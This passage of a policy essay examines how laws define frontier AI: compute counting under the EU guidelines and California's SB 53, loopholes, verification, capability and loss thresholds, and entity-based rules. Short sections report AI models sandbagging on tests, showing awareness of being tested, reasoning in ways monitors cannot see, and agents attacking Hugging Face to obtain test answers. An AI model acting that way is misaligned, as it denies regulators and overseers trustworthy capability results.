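The most detailed official answer is the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Their general rule is to count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. California's SB 53 (2025) covers the question in only one sentence, which adds later training to the original run.

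| Computing used for | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Writing private synthetic data (training text that a model produces), including what the developer throws away | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training older weights that the new model starts from | Counts | Counts if the developer modifies an earlier model |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
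| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments with discarded results | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Does not count | Not mentioned |

Generating data that the developer later discards can account for most of the compute. Suppose a 100-billion-parameter model generates 100 solutions of 10,000 tokens to each of a million problems, and the developer trains the same model on the best solution to each. Generating the 10^12 tokens takes about 2 × 10^23 operations, while training on the 10^10 tokens that the developer keeps takes 6 × 10^21. The Commission counts both, because the developer could not have picked the best solutions without producing the others. In California, the compute used to generate the solutions presumably counts if the model generates them during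 reinforcement learning, but it is unclear whether it counts if another model generated them a month earlier.

Developers also learn from failed experiments, but those experiments affect the next model only through what the staff have learned. If they counted, a laboratory would have to add much of its research budget to the total for every model it released.

The usual formula for training compute can overstate the total for a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token through only some of its parameters. For DeepSeek's V3, counting all 671 billion parameters gives 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the EU threshold. Counting only the parameters each token uses gives 3.3 × 10^24, which is the right figure because the law counts operations that the chips performed. The Commission offers the formula only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

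Developers can also merge two models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computing. The guidelines add up the compute used to train both. If two models were trained separately with 6 × 10^24 operations each, the merged model would count as 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold, even if it is hardly better than either original.

The compute used to train a teacher model does not count towards a student model distilled from it, however much was used. It would count if the student were built from the teacher's weights instead of learning the same abilities from text. The exclusion is practical, since a company that distils a rival's model usually can't know how much compute the rival used. But it leaves out what may be the main source of the student's ability.

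### A chain of three companies

Rowan, Willow and Aspen are invented companies. Rowan trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights. Willow fine-tunes it with another 5 × 10^24 operations. Aspen uses Willow's model to generate text, then trains a new, smaller model from scratch on that text. Aspen uses 10^24 operations in total, including those used to generate the text. All three companies offer their models in Europe and the United States.

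In the EU, Willow becomes the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm). The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute.

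| Company | Compute | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowan | 3 × 10^25 | Upper category, unless it rebuts the presumption | Not covered |
| Willow | 5 × 10^24, for a total of 3.5 × 10^25 | Not a provider, because it added only a sixth | Not covered |
| Aspen | 10^24 | Provider of an ordinary general-purpose model | Not covered |

Whether Willow's fine-tuning brings heavy duties or none depends on whether Willow knows Rowan's figure. If Rowan keeps it secret and Willow can't reasonably estimate it, the guidelines replace the threshold with a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Willow's 5 × 10^24 operations exceed that, so it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission.

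Multiplying every figure by ten shows how the American laws differ. Rowan, at 3 × 10^26, is a frontier developer in all three states. Willow's version, at a total of 3.5 × 10^26, counts as a frontier model because SB 53 includes the original run. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and Willow used only 5 × 10^25. On the plain reading, Willow has made a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer, so it does not have to report on the model to the state. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, addressed this case directly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the bill treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

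Aspen's student model, now at 10^25 operations, is still far below the states' threshold. It would have counted as a frontier model under New York's original RAISE Act, because the distillation would have cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, above the act's $5 million limit. But the act would probably not have applied to Aspen itself, since it covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The distillation clause would therefore have mainly affected large laboratories that distilled their own models.

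Governor Hochul had complained that the original bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. The department probably could not use that power to bring distilled models back, since the legislature took them out.

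### Open weights in many hands

Once Rowan has published its weights, thousands of people can alter them. Nearly all of them will fall below the one-third criterion, and the European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet it. The criterion also applies to each modifier separately, so if ten companies in succession each add a tenth of the original compute, they double the total but none of them becomes a provider.

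Small modifications can be dangerous too. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards built into a model, though controls on the platform that serves it may survive. Removing safeguards takes far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still treat whoever removes them as a provider, because the one-third criterion is only indicative and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. It would then have to find that person, and many people who alter open weights have no company or product to regulate.

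A developer outside Europe can also pass its duties to another company. If the developer clearly excludes the EU market, the company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the provider.

### Weights, a family or a system

Developers often make several versions of a model from one pre-training run. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from that run as the same model, before and after release. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 operations on pre-training and then makes five versions, each with 1.5 × 10^24 operations of further training. Each version alone comes to 9.5 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold, but all five together come to 1.55 × 10^25, counting pre-training once. The guidelines do not address such a case, though their broad notion of a model supports using the larger total.

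SB 53 requires developers to publish a report for each new model and each "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers decide in their own safety frameworks when a modification is substantial enough, so they have some control over how often they must report.

The American texts also differ on what a model is. SB 53 defines it as a kind of "engineered or machine-based system", whereas *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the House discussion draft, defines it in terms of a set of parameters. The difference hardly affects the compute total, because connecting a model to a browser or a payment account requires no training. It matters more after an accident, when a company could use the parameter-based definition to argue that its model only produced text and that other software did the damage.

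Lawmakers can address added tools without broadening the definition of "model". California's SB 1047 counted giving a model access to tools, or removing its safeguards, as a "post-training modification", according to a State Assembly analysis. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) similarly defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This approach is sensible because it responds to the change that created the danger. However, the bill uses the same term in its rule for counting compute, where a definition based on deployment makes little sense.

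### Models that never leave the company

California's law does not exempt a powerful model because its developer uses it only for its own research, but the developer must publish the short public report only when it makes the model available to others. Large developers' safety frameworks must also cover internal use, and their summaries of the risks of that use are due every three months by default.

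The EU's duties apply when a company places a model on the market. The Commission reads this to include internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. A model used internally to process customers' insurance claims would qualify. It is less clear whether a model that only helps engineers design the next model would. The company could call this research, which the Act excludes before release, but the Commission could reply that the company's commercial products depend on it. As AI does more of AI development, this uncertainty affects some of the models that regulators have most reason to know about.

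### Loopholes and replies

Ansari's *Beyond Training* summarises earlier work on four ways to get frontier abilities from a model below a compute threshold: fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of one, enlarging one, and using more computing power for each answer. Engineers have good reasons to use all four methods even where no law applies, so using them is not evidence of evasion.

Developers already distil models. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek openly released six smaller models that it had made by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model. There is no comparable public evidence that a developer has split up a training run, or relabelled part of it as an experiment, to stay outside an AI law. But there is reason to expect that someone will try, because some banks shrink their balance sheets in December and Nvidia has redesigned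 chips to stay under regulatory thresholds. The lack of known cases offers little reassurance, because developers keep their figures secret and the Commission could not impose fines under these rules until August 2026.

| Kind of loophole | Drafting reply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing training into stages | Add the stages together | SB 53 and the EU guidelines |
| Dividing a business among related companies | Count affiliates as one | Revenue under SB 53; revenue and AI spending under the FRONTIER Act |
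| Timing income or spending around a cutoff date | Use a longer period | The FRONTIER Act's 36 months |
| Building on another company's weights | Count the inherited compute, or set a threshold for modifications | The EU guidelines and SB 1047 |
| Learning from another model's outputs | Cover distilled models separately | The original RAISE Act |

SB 53 combines the revenue of related companies, but its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that one "person" has used, so a group could avoid the definition by splitting the work among affiliates. A court might disregard an artificial split, but it would be simpler for the statute to count affiliates' compute together.

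No list will anticipate every arrangement, so lawmakers sometimes add a general anti-evasion clause. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, for example, and federal law makes it a crime to split a payment to avoid the report. An AI law could likewise count the stages of training together if a developer split them mainly to stay below the threshold, though SB 53's definitions contain no such clause. Intent would be harder to prove than with cash, because a developer can nearly always give a technical reason for training in stages.

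### Who can check the figure?

All these rules depend on numbers that developers calculate themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the European, American and British approaches and found that none had an independent technical way to verify reported training compute.

Outsiders still know little about the compute used to train Anthropic's models, even after the company's disclosure in December. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that publishing the information hurt the company competitively, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But the company gave only an upper limit on training compute for "most" of the year's models, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, had to guess that these probably included Opus 4.5 to 4.8. SB 53 does not settle such questions, because the public reports it requires need not include training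 compute.

The EU goes further by requiring a provider that crosses 10^25 to give the Commission its estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30 percent, so a developer that honestly calculates 9 × 10^24 might have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

The EU is also better placed than the states to check developers' claims that they are below the threshold. Providers of ordinary general-purpose models must document their training and show the documents to the Commission's AI Office on request, unless they release the model under a free and open-source licence. California's SB 53 does not require a company that says it is below the threshold to prove it. The audits in Illinois will not help check such claims, because they apply only to large frontier developers.

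Ansari's paper on hardware rates several possible checks by how close they are to use:

- *Cloud billing records* already show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but each provider sees only its own customers, and nobody sees a developer's private data centre this way.
- *Software that recognises AI training* from power use and network traffic has reached 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.
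- *Electricity meters* can reveal a large computing site, but they can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.
- *Meters inside the chips* would count operations directly. They need an estimated 18 months to four years of development, then about four more years to spread widely enough.

A perfect meter could show that a data centre performed 2 × 10^26 operations, but not how many of them count towards the legal figure. The EU guidelines exclude failed experiments and safety tests but include operations used to generate synthetic data that was later discarded. Telling these apart requires access to the developer's internal records. Outside measurements are more useful for showing that a claim is impossible, for instance when a company reports more training than its chips could have performed.

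Inspectors inside the company could examine those records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk staff, and to have them monitor figures such as how it allocates its compute. In October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had employee-like access. But Anthropic granted this access voluntarily, and a developer with something to hide could refuse.

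When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The legislature could start by requiring every developer whose training compute exceeds a lower threshold, perhaps 10^25, to keep records of that compute and show them to the state on request. This would place little burden on developers and would let officials check a developer's claim that its compute is just below 10^26.

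## Can a law define frontier AI by what a model can do?

Lawmakers worry about what a finished model can do, which even a complete record of its training compute would not show. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, defines frontier AI by capability because capability relates more directly to risk than computing power or research spending does. Most developers do the same in their own safety frameworks, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies.

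### Absolute, relative and index definitions

An absolute definition covers any model that can do a named dangerous thing, regardless of what other models can do. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that provides clear instructions for making a highly lethal and contagious pathogen. A technical report by the Forum describes how to test for such an ability. Novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, with and without the model's help, and the testers compare how often they succeed. If 10 percent succeed alone and 35 percent succeed with the model, the model has raised the success rate by 25 percentage points. The law would have to specify how large an increase is too large.

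An absolute definition, which sets a fixed level of capability, has the closest connection to harm. A model that can help a novice obtain a pathogen is no safer after a rival releases a better one. An absolute definition can also cover a specialised biology model that does badly on general tests. Brundage and colleagues concede that their own definition would miss such a model.

A relative definition compares a model with the best ones. Under the Frontier Model Forum's definition, a general-purpose model is frontier if it outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities. Brundage and colleagues compare scores on many general benchmarks and include any general-purpose model or system that is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". Because their definition includes systems, a developer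 could bring an older model back to the frontier by giving it better tools. The EU AI Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities" is also relative.

The advantage of a relative definition is that its threshold rises as models improve, without a new vote in the legislature. It also directs attention to the newest models, which Brundage and colleagues consider the least well understood. Nobody has to predict which abilities will turn out to be dangerous.

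A law could also use a composite index, which merges many tests into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on the statistical model by Ho and colleagues that gives each test a difficulty and each model an ability. The method, called item response theory, comes from educational testing. In its standard form, it predicts a model's score on a test like this:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

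Here *s* measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. On a test with a difficulty of 150 and an *s* of 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 should score 50 percent, one with 170 88 percent and one with 190 98 percent. The first 20 points of extra ability add 38 percentage points but the next 20 add only 10, so an easy test barely separates the best models. The index can use harder tests for those models and still keep old and new models on one scale. According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it can estimate a model's ability from whichever tests the model has taken.

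A threshold on the index would still be blurry. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 in November 2025, with a confidence range from 151.5 to 158.4. If the legal threshold were 155, nobody could be sure whether the model was above it. Legislators would also have to specify whose index they meant. Anthropic has its own version, built from hundreds of mostly internal tests, and according to the notes on *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

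### How quickly scores age

Suppose a legislature had defined a frontier model in 2020 as one that scored at least 80 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The best model of that year, GPT-3, scored 43.9 percent. The newsletter Understanding AI reports scores of 86.4 percent for GPT-4, 88.7 percent for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 percent. Raising the threshold would not have helped for long, because the exam can barely distinguish between models that score so close to that limit.

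Newer tests become obsolete faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent. By comparison, New York's RAISE Act will take effect about a year and a half after the legislature passed it.

The ageing of a test score is a serious problem only if the score is meant to pick out the best models. If a certain result on a hacking test means that a model can cripple a hospital, the law should cover every model that achieves it, even when there are hundreds. An absolute definition is supposed to cover more models over time. But the danger that a result indicates can change, for instance when hospitals fix the weaknesses that the test used. The Frontier Model Forum warns that capability thresholds alone can miss this kind of context.

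Relative definitions don't go out of date in the same way, but the size of the category depends on the speed of progress. If the leading model gains 5 index points in a year, a model must be within 5 points of it to count as frontier. If the leader gains 25 points, a model can count while 25 points behind, so the category may include many cheap and ordinary products. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that very few systems would count after a slowdown.

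A model can also leave the category without becoming safer, much as a bank's score can fall because other banks grew. And if "state of the art" includes secret models, a rival can't know how far behind it is. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on the company's internal index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. Under the Forum's definition, the unreleased model would not raise the threshold for other models until it had been widely deployed for a year.

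### Elicitation and deliberate failure

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard test setup and 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. A law with a threshold of 80 percent would have covered the model only if it was tested with the adapted setup.

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's abilities. Testers can write better prompts, supply tools, let the model work for longer or improve the scaffold, the software that manages its steps. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* treats the difference between low and high elicitation as large enough to need separate forecasts on tests of programming, hacking and AI research. The low forecasts are deliberately conservative because they assume an unoptimised agent that uses no extra computing power for its answers.

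A legal test therefore has to specify how hard testers must try. The sensible standard is the effort a capable criminal or hostile state would make, including attempts to get around the model's safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Even then, the result may not last, because users who find a better scaffold a year after release can push a model over the legal threshold even if its developer changes nothing.

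A low score may also be deliberate. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) assume in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that an AI system can hide an ability but not fake one. A model that can write a working exploit can pretend to fail, but a model without that ability can't produce one. They note that researchers have occasionally caught models underperforming strategically, which is known as sandbagging. A pass is therefore strong evidence that a model belongs in the category, while a fail is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

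Tests whose answers a model can memorise or steal are an exception, as OpenAI's agents tried to do when they attacked Hugging Face. Under a capability law, however, a developer would be tempted to make its model look less capable. It could train the model to do badly on the specific questions in the official test, or put little effort into its own testing.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) objects that benchmarks in general fail to capture how models "perform for the test", and recommends governing through inquiry. That is a good reason to let officials investigate beyond a fixed list of tests, but a weaker one for abandoning scores, because a company still has to know when its duties begin.

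Timing is a further difficulty for any capability definition. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out that regulators had largely relied on larger pre-training runs producing more capable models, which let them roughly predict a model's ability from what went into it. Caputo thought the gains from larger runs might be running out. Progress in pre-training has since sped up again, but reinforcement learning and longer reasoning now contribute so much that the scale of pre-training is a poor guide to what the finished model can do.

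A developer therefore can't plan what a model will be able to do as reliably as it can plan how much compute to use. California's law can cover a developer that intends to cross the compute threshold, but an equivalent clause about ability would achieve little, because nearly every ambitious lab intends to build one of the best models.

### OpenAI and Anthropic on pre-training loss

Pre-training loss is available sooner than test results for the finished model. For each token in a text that the model has not seen, researchers record the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

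loss = −average of ln(probability of the actual next token)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40 percent would have a loss (also called log-perplexity) of 0.92. At 50 percent, the loss would be 0.69.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by loss and base shared safety standards on it. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 summarises his reasons in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Loss captures broad ability in one number and doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as benchmark scores do. It can signal abilities that nobody has tested for yet, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

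Pachocki proposes setting "common limits" in stages. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross it until researchers had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but wrote "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

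That range may be close. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. From there, at the recent rate, the loss would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four.

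A single limit on loss per token would treat companies unequally, though, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give the right word a probability of 25 percent. The one that treats the word as a single token has a loss of 1.39 for that token, while the one that splits it into two has an average loss of 0.69 per token, although it has predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim warned that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so a limit that ignored this difference would stop it sooner than OpenAI. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to adjust for, which seems right, because researchers could test every model on the same text and divide the total loss by the number of characters.

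Kaplan replied to Pachocki's post two weeks later. He accepted that loss forecasts well how strong a model will be after pre-training, and he considers it a far better guide to ability than total training compute. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run, even with no limits on its research.

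He still thinks a limit should not be based on loss alone, partly because loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. Below are some of the figures he gave, as reported by 机器之心. The losses are comparable only within each company.

| Company | Model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's internal index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
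| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Loss and ability move together over long periods, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points more than 3.5 Sonnet at the same loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found the same thing in OpenAI's chart, where loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Part of the gap between the companies' scores in the table may come from a difference in elicitation, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal setup but OpenAI's in the publicly available one.

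Kaplan explained that a developer could make its loss look worse by changing how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) falls at the end of pre-training, or by adding a second training goal. Customers don't pay for low loss, but they do pay for what the finished model can do. To look weak on a broad index of those abilities, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie. This is a good argument for using an index instead of a single benchmark, because a developer can make its model fail one benchmark selectively.

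Kaplan has weaker evidence that heavier reinforcement learning, which a cap on pre-training would encourage, is riskier. Anthropic compared four models that had gone through the same later training, and the ones with stronger pre-training misbehaved less in its automated audit. Scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may partly explain its good behavior. Stronger pre-training also lets models do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan answers that the models used as monitors will also improve.

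He would keep loss as an early warning and also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants at least as much attention on monitoring and on AI's share of model development as on the usual performance measures. Both companies are discussing voluntary limits, not statutes. A statute could not use loss as its only test, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, but officials could still use it partway through training to identify models that deserve early testing.

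### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Developers already use capability thresholds to decide what precautions a model needs. Their safety frameworks name abilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training to create and deploy biological or nuclear weapons. Developers test for these abilities and strengthen their safeguards if they find them. Some frameworks start from outcomes instead. The developer describes how someone could use a model to cause a particular catastrophe, then tests whether the model could uniquely enable it. The word "uniquely" makes the threshold partly relative, because a new model may not cross it if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere.

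These thresholds focus on the severe dangers that most frontier laws are meant to address. But they would make a poor legal trigger as they stand, because the company chooses the threshold, runs the test and decides whether its model has crossed it. The Frontier Model Forum says that how to make that decision is still an open question. Brundage and colleagues add that companies often set very high levels for unacceptable risk. If crossing a threshold also brought a company under the law, the company would have a reason to set the level even higher. Two companies with equally dangerous models could also have different legal duties.

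California's SB 53 avoids this by using compute and revenue to decide who is covered. The framework governs only what a large developer must do once it is covered. A state that wanted to decide coverage by what a model can do would need one list of abilities and tests that applied to every developer.

A law based on capabilities would also need people to check the test results. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels was feasible in January 2026. They estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. If the law exempted every developer with a low score, regulators would have to trust many results that nobody had the staff to verify.

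### Compute first, then tests

Critics may object to a capability definition because it is vague. A developer told that its model must not "match the most advanced" has to guess what that means, a little as Rudy Stanko had to guess what speed Montana considered reasonable. The EU combines its vague definition with a rebuttable presumption at 10^25 operations, so a provider knows from its own records when it must notify the Commission. The vagueness matters mainly when a provider wants to leave the category, and by then it has a finished or nearly finished model to test.

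The procedure doesn't make the comparison itself precise, since the Act names no benchmarks that would settle it. Lawmakers could add that detail in a two-step design. The Frontier Model Forum considers compute at best an initial filter, and under this design it would decide only who must test. The results would decide who has the heavier duties:

1. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 operations must protect the weights during training, run a published set of tests before release and give the results to the regulator.
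2. The heavier duties apply if the model has a named dangerous ability, or if its general ability is no more than a year behind the best.

Brundage and colleagues suggest combining a threshold for general ability with thresholds for particular risks, so that a model meeting any one of them would count as frontier AI. A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, so the regulator could repeat some of the tests and try harder to draw out what the model can do.

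Larch, the invented developer, trained its chatbot with 5 × 10^25 operations, so it would have to test the model. Suppose the model scores 148 on an official index, with a range from 145 to 151, and the threshold is 154, the score of the best model of a year ago. The whole range is below the threshold, so the model is not frontier by general ability. If the range had reached 155, the law could presume that the model was covered until further tests showed otherwise. But if the biology experiment shows that the model raises novices' success rate by 25 percentage points and the legal limit is 10, Larch would have the heavier duties despite the model's modest overall score.

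The first step, set at 10^25 operations, would miss DeepSeek's V3. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would include it, but a training run of that size costs only about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, and an experiment with dozens of novices could be a large extra expense for a company on that budget. Regulators could ask such companies for automated benchmark results first and require the experiment only for models that do well.

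## Should the law define the developer or the use instead of the model?

Compute counts and capability tests both start with a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, starts with the company that builds it. The paper proposes a law for the few businesses that develop the most powerful AI, between five and ten in the United States. Lawmakers can also start with what people use AI for, or with how hard it would be for people to do without it.

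### Why start with the company?

Models change faster than the companies that make them. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly used too little compute for the bill to cover it.

A law about models also has to settle awkward questions about how a model was designed. Suppose a covered model discovers a much more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a successor below the threshold. The legislature must decide whether the successor is covered because a covered model invented its design, and whether the answer changes if human researchers helped. Three states could easily answer these questions in three different ways. If the definition depends on what the company spends, the law covers the developer either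 way.

The paper compares AI with banking and pharmaceuticals. Once a pill has left the factory, the manufacturer's actions rarely make it more dangerous, so regulators approve drugs one at a time. A sound financial product can suddenly become risky if the bank behind it fails in another part of its business. The banking comparison suits a chatbot the developer runs on its own servers and keeps updating. Open weights are more like the pill, since the developer can no longer change the copies other people hold.

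Some risks also lie outside any single model:

- A developer guards a valuable algorithm poorly, and a foreign government steals it to train a powerful model of its own.
- An employee whom nobody vetted properly sabotages the company's internal safety systems.
- A capable agent that lacks secret knowledge about pathogens works with a much weaker model that has it.
- Dozens or hundreds of small models, each below any threshold, divide a task among themselves.

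The Hugging Face attack resembled the last case in that hundreds of agents took part. Testing one agent alone might not have revealed what they could do together. AIG's combined losses posed a similar problem for financial supervisors.

Under an entity-based law, a covered developer might have to report regularly on whether it had found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or running. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a serious added risk. Nobody would need to determine whether the decision had created a "new model", a question that SB 53 partly leaves to large developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not say how strict the duties should be, but they mention options ranging from simple disclosure, to a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to something like the constant inspection of nuclear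 power plants.

### A billion dollars of research

The paper's sample text covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The research must aim, expressly or foreseeably, at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason about as well as a typical human, or better. The text therefore still relies on a definition of a model. That definition matters less here, because a company that spends billions on chatbots can hardly deny that it is trying to build such models, but a robotics company might have a real argument that it is not.

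Ball and Ramakrishnan offer several variations. The law could count only spending on computing, or combine spending with a compute threshold. It could also use a model to identify the company, so that training one model with 10^26 operations would bring all of the developer's risky activities under the law. This last version would fix part of the problem that Kaplan's disclosure exposed, because Anthropic's more efficient models would come under the same duties as its largest one if that one had crossed the threshold.

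A developer might try to divide its research budget among several companies, but courts can already treat companies under common control as one in banking, bankruptcy and labour law. An artificial split would also be fairly obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. A year's research spending is harder to hide than a bank's derivatives on 31 December, though accountants could still argue about which costs count as research.

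### Cheap entrants

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes that generic thresholds based on the developer are "generally undesirable". A headcount test could miss Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which have few employees compared with large companies. A test based on a company's total size could cover an enormous firm in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

Neither objection weakens the Carnegie proposal much, because its threshold of a billion dollars in spending on general-purpose AI research is specific to AI development. A laboratory with 1,000 employees may meet it even though a supermarket chain with 100,000 doesn't. The California working group's other example, DeepSeek, is harder to answer.

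The final training run for DeepSeek's V3 would have cost just under $5 million at $2 per chip-hour, on the same efficiency assumptions as before. The company's whole research budget was certainly much larger, but $1 billion would pay for more than 200 such runs. The cost of catching up also keeps falling. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, matching the result of a $140 million training run will cost less than $4 million in two years, even if chips get no cheaper.

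Ball and Ramakrishnan take this objection more seriously than the one about evasion. They accept that dangerous abilities may spread to many developers behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good way to regulate those developers. Strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they recommend investing heavily in the defences of critical infrastructure. They still want special rules for the leading companies, where new kinds of risk are likely to appear first.

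That is a good defence of a law meant mainly to inform the government about the newest systems, but a poor defence of one meant to stop people from getting help with a pathogen, because a small company's model can give the same help as a large company's.

### What the $500 million tests do

The $500 million revenue threshold in California, New York and Illinois spares companies that may not be able to afford a safety framework. But it is a poor guide to which companies can afford to train a dangerous model, because investors often pay for training long before a company earns much from customers.

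Former employees of a large laboratory set up Hawthorn, a hypothetical company, in January 2027 with $3 billion from investors. It plans to spend $1.2 billion on AI research that year. About $420 million of this pays for a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations, and Hawthorn releases the model in October. Its revenue, all from AI, is $100 million in 2027 and $700 million in 2028.

| Test | What counts | When it covers Hawthorn |
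|---|---|---|
| Carnegie sample text | More than $1 billion of AI research spending, past or planned | January 2027 |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | A model above 10^25 FLOP, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Around the end of 2027 |
| California's heavier duties | A model above 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in total revenue the year before | January 2029 |

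Hawthorn would be subject to California's lighter duties once it started training, but it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework until fifteen months after it released the model. If Hawthorn gave its weights away and earned little from them, the heavier duties might never apply.

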